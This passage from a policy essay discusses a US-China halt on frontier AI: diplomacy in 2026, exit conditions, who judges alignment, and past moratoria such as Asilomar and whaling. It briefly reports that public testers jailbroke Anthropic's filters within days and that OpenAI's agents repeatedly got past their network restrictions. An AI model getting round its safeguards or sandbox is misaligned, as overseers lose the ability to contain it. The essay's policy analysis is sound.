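Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers to leaving that they left out of the draft. Each superpower could have a switch that permanently disabled the other's data centres, or new chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Members could also put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them. With any of these in place, even a superpower would lose a great deal by leaving. But a government could also use the switch as a weapon in a dispute over trade or Taiwan, and the danger would grow as economies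 came to depend more on AI.

### Where the United States and China stand

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI several times in the second half of 2026, but they have not publicly discussed a halt. Their officials talked about AI during trade talks in September, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

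On 19 November, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account, agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The understanding goes further than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons, but it does not limit how capable a model may be.

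Trump said after the summit that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes him as ruling out any regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A halt on frontier AI very likely would do that. Some members of Congress want much stricter rules. VOA reports that the Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

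This diplomacy covers parts of the first two of the six stages that Scher and colleagues imagine. The presidents share a position on one military use of AI, and officials have a way to talk about incidents. The two governments have not announced joint tracking of chips or advance notice of large training runs, both of which come before the ban in that scenario.

The United States is trying to slow China down. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that, by the end of 2027, China would have got nearly a third of its advanced computing power from such rentals and another 7% from smuggled chips.

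Gan's model gives a rough estimate of the restrictions' effect. In the model, research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so losing 40% of its computing power would slow China's own research by about 23% and add about a month and a half to the time it needs to catch up. Even perfect enforcement would gain the United States little time, if the model is roughly right about how much China learns from American advances.

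China's Commerce Ministry said the restrictions broke understandings between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium and other minerals that American manufacturers need. According to The Straits Times, this suggests China wants to keep the trade truce for now. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at a G20 summit in Florida.

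The restrictions could also weaken a future agreement. Denying chips to a country that breaks the ban works only if that country needs foreign chips, and China is trying to end its dependence on them. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they may still buy, because they were building up their own supply. If Chinese chipmaking is years behind, as he believes, the United States can still offer China better chips in return for joining a halt, but that offer will become less attractive each year as Chinese factories improve.

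## How long it would last, and what would end it

Before giving up their most advanced AI projects, the United States and China would each want to know how long a treaty would bind them. A treaty can set an end date, list conditions that must be met before it ends, or commit the parties to writing those conditions later. Plan A sets a date, with development restarting in 2040. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and the MIRI draft rely on conditions.

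### A date, conditions, or a later decision

A fixed end date is the easiest ending to check, but it isn't tied to whether the danger has passed. Arms-control treaties often include an option to extend. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons from 2011, had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years. The two countries extended it just before it was due to expire, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026.

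A known end date would also let companies order chips and hire engineers for the day after the halt. They would then lose money if governments extended the halt. If alignment was still unsolved, negotiators would need a new agreement just when the lobbying against one was strongest.

Conditions for ending the moratorium can track the danger more closely than a fixed date, but someone has to judge whether they are met, and nobody yet knows how to define a safe superintelligence. A treaty could leave the definition until later, much as the Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members to research on the ozone layer without limiting any chemicals. The Montreal Protocol added limits two years later.

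A 2026 survey of existing treaties adapts that model to a limit on training compute, but reverses the order. The restrictions would apply from the first day, and the terms for lifting them would come later. The survey compares seven kinds of ending, including the plain absence of an exit condition:

| What would end the halt | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Respect for sovereignty | Precedent |
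|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| A lack of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparing for advanced AI | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

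The central difficulty is that no ending scores high on both accuracy and verification, though these scores are qualitative judgements. The survey therefore recommends a combination. The halt would last five years, and the parties would set up an organisation at the start to propose conditions for resuming. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic damage to society. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end.

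A member could leave earlier only because of extraordinary events, and would have to give four months' notice. The survey includes this clause mainly because a country outside the agreement might build frontier AI. If no outsider could, the survey would leave the clause out.

Five years under a halt would at least show how well safety research goes without new frontier models. But the organisation's staff might be slow to propose conditions for lifting the halt, since lifting it would end the organisation's main purpose. Governments would also have to approve their proposals, and some would be impatient to restart development.

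The survey's five-year plan and the MIRI draft differ most in what happens when the parties disagree. Under the five-year plan the halt ends unless the parties agree to extend it, whereas the MIRI draft continues the halt unless the United States and China both agree to lift it, although either can formally withdraw.

Suppose AI is still unsafe after five years, and each of two governments has a 20% chance of wrongly believing it is safe. If their errors are independent, there is a 4% chance (0.2²) that both are wrong and lift the MIRI halt, and a 36% chance (1 − 0.8²) that at least one is wrong and refuses to extend the five-year halt. If AI has become safe, and each government has a 20% chance of not realising it, the MIRI halt continues needlessly 36% of the time and the five-year halt 4% of the time.

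Real governments would see much of the same evidence, so the gap would be smaller. Still, anyone who thinks one mistaken restart could kill everyone should prefer the MIRI rule, while a government afraid of being trapped in a permanent halt would be more willing to sign an agreement with the other rule.

Hardware could also delay the end of a moratorium. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group propose a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones, some with a model's weights built into the circuits. Governments would phase out the older chips as the new ones became available. The group thinks such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

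A new president could not quickly undo a halt of this kind, because developers would have to wait for factories to start making training chips again. The delay would be valuable if the president was wrong about the danger, but if researchers had solved alignment, it would also make patients wait longer for new medicines.

### Who would judge the conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* makes lifting its ban conditional on scientific agreement about safety and on public support. It does not specify who would decide whether these conditions had been met, or how much agreement or support would be enough. The conditions are also only a minimum, so meeting both would not oblige anyone to lift the ban.

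A scientific consensus depends on who counts as a scientist. Machine-learning researchers, alignment specialists and computer security experts might give different answers, and a government could get the answer it wanted by choosing the panel. A long halt would make the panel harder to choose, since after twenty years many of the people who had built frontier models would have retired. Negotiators could limit manipulation by agreeing, before the halt began, on the panel's membership rules, a secret ballot and the required majority.

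Public support is easier to measure but also easier to sway. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi reports that the organisers' own poll found 64% in favour of waiting and only 5% in favour of the status quo. A question that mentioned delayed cures might have produced a different result. Companies could also advertise heavily before a vote, and Chinese citizens could not campaign freely on either side. Public approval would make a restart more legitimate, but it would not be evidence that the restart was safe.

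Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for ending their halt:

- alignment researchers have a record, over years, of successfully solving problems in their field;
- experts agree that methods for aligning a superintelligence work;
- strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems;
- a globally monitored project develops advanced AI with due caution.

World leaders might add other conditions, such as a solution to mass unemployment. But the list appears only in the explanation that accompanies the draft agreement, and Scher and colleagues say its details are open to debate. The articles set no conditions for ending the halt, and only the Executive Council can amend the articles. In practice, the American and Chinese governments would therefore judge whether the four conditions had been met, and they could end the halt even if none had been.

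A long record of solved problems is a sensible thing to ask for, but it proves less than it seems to. If researchers have solved n comparable problems without a failure, the highest failure rate q that is still consistent with that record, at the usual 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05.

Twenty successes in a row are therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 14%. To rule out a rate above 1%, researchers would need about 300 in a row. The formula also assumes that the next problem resembles the earlier ones, whereas Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems more capable than any that exist during the halt. Researchers could improve their record by choosing easy problems, so someone else should choose the problems.

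A test can mislead even when its designers are honest, as experience with jailbreaks shows. In 2024 Anthropic paid outside testers to get past a new set of filters on one of its models. After about 3,000 hours, nobody had found a method that worked on all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic opened a challenge to the public in 2025, and within five days several people had gotten past the filters on every question in it. If a treaty had used the private test as its exit condition, the system would have passed even though a larger group could break it in less than a week.

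A stricter condition would require developers to list all the concepts a model uses internally and show how those concepts produce each answer. This would be much harder to fake, but researchers have not agreed on a precise version of the test, and possibly no highly capable model could pass it.

Controls on misuse are easier to observe, because people would keep using existing models during the halt. If criminals could still do great harm with them, governments would have good reason to wait before lifting it. The AI Risk Repository, a public database, counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. A fall in such incidents would be encouraging, but it would not show that the controls would work on a stronger model. Governments could also manipulate the count by staging incidents to prolong the halt or hiding them to end it.

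It is easy to check whether a joint project exists, but its existence does not make AI safe. The project would need its own rule for when to train a stronger model, so the decision would only move to another body. Any country whose membership was essential could also block the end of the halt by refusing to join, or demand concessions for joining.

Technical experts might judge most of these conditions better than the two governments. The conditional treaty described earlier, which the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* summarises, lets AI safety institutes decide when development must pause, and they could also decide when it may resume. But each institute depends on its own government, so the parties would need to let institutes from rival countries repeat one another's tests.

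Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the halt could end for a reason unrelated to safety. If leaders came to believe that a secret project was close to building superintelligence, they might weigh that risk against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. No list of conditions would prevent that, because the leaders would be acting out of fear. The best protection is good inspections, which would let leaders check whether the secret project was real.

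### Four earlier moratoria

Governments and scientists have halted dangerous or harmful activities before, with very different results. The table lists the nuclear powers' two pauses in testing separately.

| Moratorium | What it stopped | Length | Exemptions | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Two types of experiment, voluntarily and worldwide | 7 months | None for those types | A conference let most work resume under containment |
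| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | US government funding for some virus experiments | 3 years 2 months | Work urgently needed for health or security | The government introduced a new review procedure |
| Commercial whaling, since 1986 | Commercial catches by members of the whaling commission | About 40 years so far | Research, Indigenous subsistence hunting and formal objections | Still in force |
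| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Tests by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | Nearly 3 years | None | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| US nuclear tests, since 1992 | Explosive tests | 33 years by October 2025 | Experiments without a nuclear chain reaction | No agreed ending |

#### Recombinant DNA

The biochemist Paul Berg's group at Stanford first stopped its own gene-splicing work in 1971. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts how rapid breakthroughs soon overtook that halt. One discovery made it much simpler to join DNA from different organisms.

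A wider call followed in July 1974, when Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The deferral would last until researchers had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

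The halt ended in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference in California, where about 150 scientists agreed, with some dissent, that most of the work should proceed even though they had not shown that it was safe. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments into four levels of risk, with stricter containment at each higher level. The most dangerous experiments, such as copying genes from highly pathogenic organisms, stayed on hold. The scientists also realised that they could breed bacteria that would barely survive outside a laboratory. For some experiments, American guidelines issued in 1976 required strains of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

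Within a few years, researchers learned from experience that the dangers were minimal, and they could relax the rules. This is the best precedent for ending an AI halt in small steps, with safeguards matched to the risk of each step. But it depended on a reliable way to contain mistakes. The closest equivalent for an AI model is a computer cut off from the internet, and OpenAI's agents repeatedly got past their network restrictions in 2026. The biologists also had less money at stake. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial ones rarely do.

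#### Gain-of-function research

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals, and asked scientists already doing such work to pause. The halt did not bind private funders or other countries. An agency head could exempt research urgently needed to protect public health or national security. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) stopped 21 projects and later let 10 of them continue.

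The main dispute over compliance was about what the pause covered. In 2016 the NIH decided that it did not cover coronavirus experiments the agency was helping to fund at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and critics have contested that decision since the Covid-19 pandemic. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government adopted a procedure for reviewing such research before funding it, although scientists still disagreed about whether the experiments were worth the risk. Adopting a review procedure was a condition the government could meet by itself, which helps explain why the pause lasted only three years.

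#### Commercial whaling

The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. It promised to assess the effects by 1990 and consider new limits. Its scientists developed a cautious method for calculating how many whales each population could safely lose. The commission endorsed the method in 1994 but has never used it to allow a commercial catch. Raising the limits takes a three-quarters majority, and many members now oppose whaling on principle.

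Critics of an AI halt can reasonably cite this case. The ban was meant to be temporary but has lasted four decades. Scientists produced what the commission had asked them for, but the ban stayed in place because the rules favoured it and its supporters had new reasons to keep it.

The whaling ban also had a badly designed exemption. Under the 1946 whaling convention, each government can issue permits for scientific research and decide how many whales its researchers may kill. Japan issued such permits from 1987 and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme, which had killed about 3,600 minke whales, was not for purposes of scientific research. Japan stopped that programme, started another the next year, and left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 to hunt commercially in its own waters. Norway used its right under the convention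 to object to the ban, and has hunted commercially since 1993.

An AI treaty would have the same weakness if each government could decide for itself which large models counted as medical research. The MIRI draft avoids this by having an international body grant exemptions, subject to an American or Chinese veto.

#### Nuclear tests

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. France, which had not joined them, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and tested more than 40 weapons in about two months. President Kennedy said in 1962 that the Soviets had been secretly preparing for many months. A government could prepare to leave an AI halt in much the same way, by collecting training data and writing code, which inspectors might not recognise as violations.

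The halt in nuclear testing that began in the 1990s has lasted much longer. An American law of 1992 allowed up to 15 more tests for limited purposes, chiefly safety, but the United States carried out none. It had already tested more than 1,000 times and could study its weapons with computer simulations and small experiments. The United States has accused Russia of conducting very small tests that break the shared understanding, which Russia denies. In October 2025 President Trump ordered a return to testing, but his energy secretary soon said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

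#### What the cases suggest

Exemptions mattered most when a party could grant itself one, as Japan did. A generous exemption did no harm when nobody needed it, as with the 15 tests allowed under the American moratorium. Both biological pauses were narrow and ended when an agreed procedure replaced them, while the whaling ban is still in force decades after its planned review. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a halt's length depends heavily on what happens when the parties disagree.

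But these cases can't show that the exit rule caused the difference. The short biological pauses were also voluntary or covered only research funded by one government. Whaling was a small industry by the 1980s, and the countries that stopped nuclear tests kept their weapons. None of the four moratoria involved rival states giving up a technology those states expected to make them far richer and stronger. All four are also famous, and moratoria that collapsed within weeks are easier to forget.

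A ban can stay in force while a member violates it. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). It has no end date and no member has ever withdrawn, which makes it one of the most successful bans in history by formal duration. But the Soviet Union, a founding member, secretly kept developing biological weapons for years, as President Yeltsin admitted in 1992.
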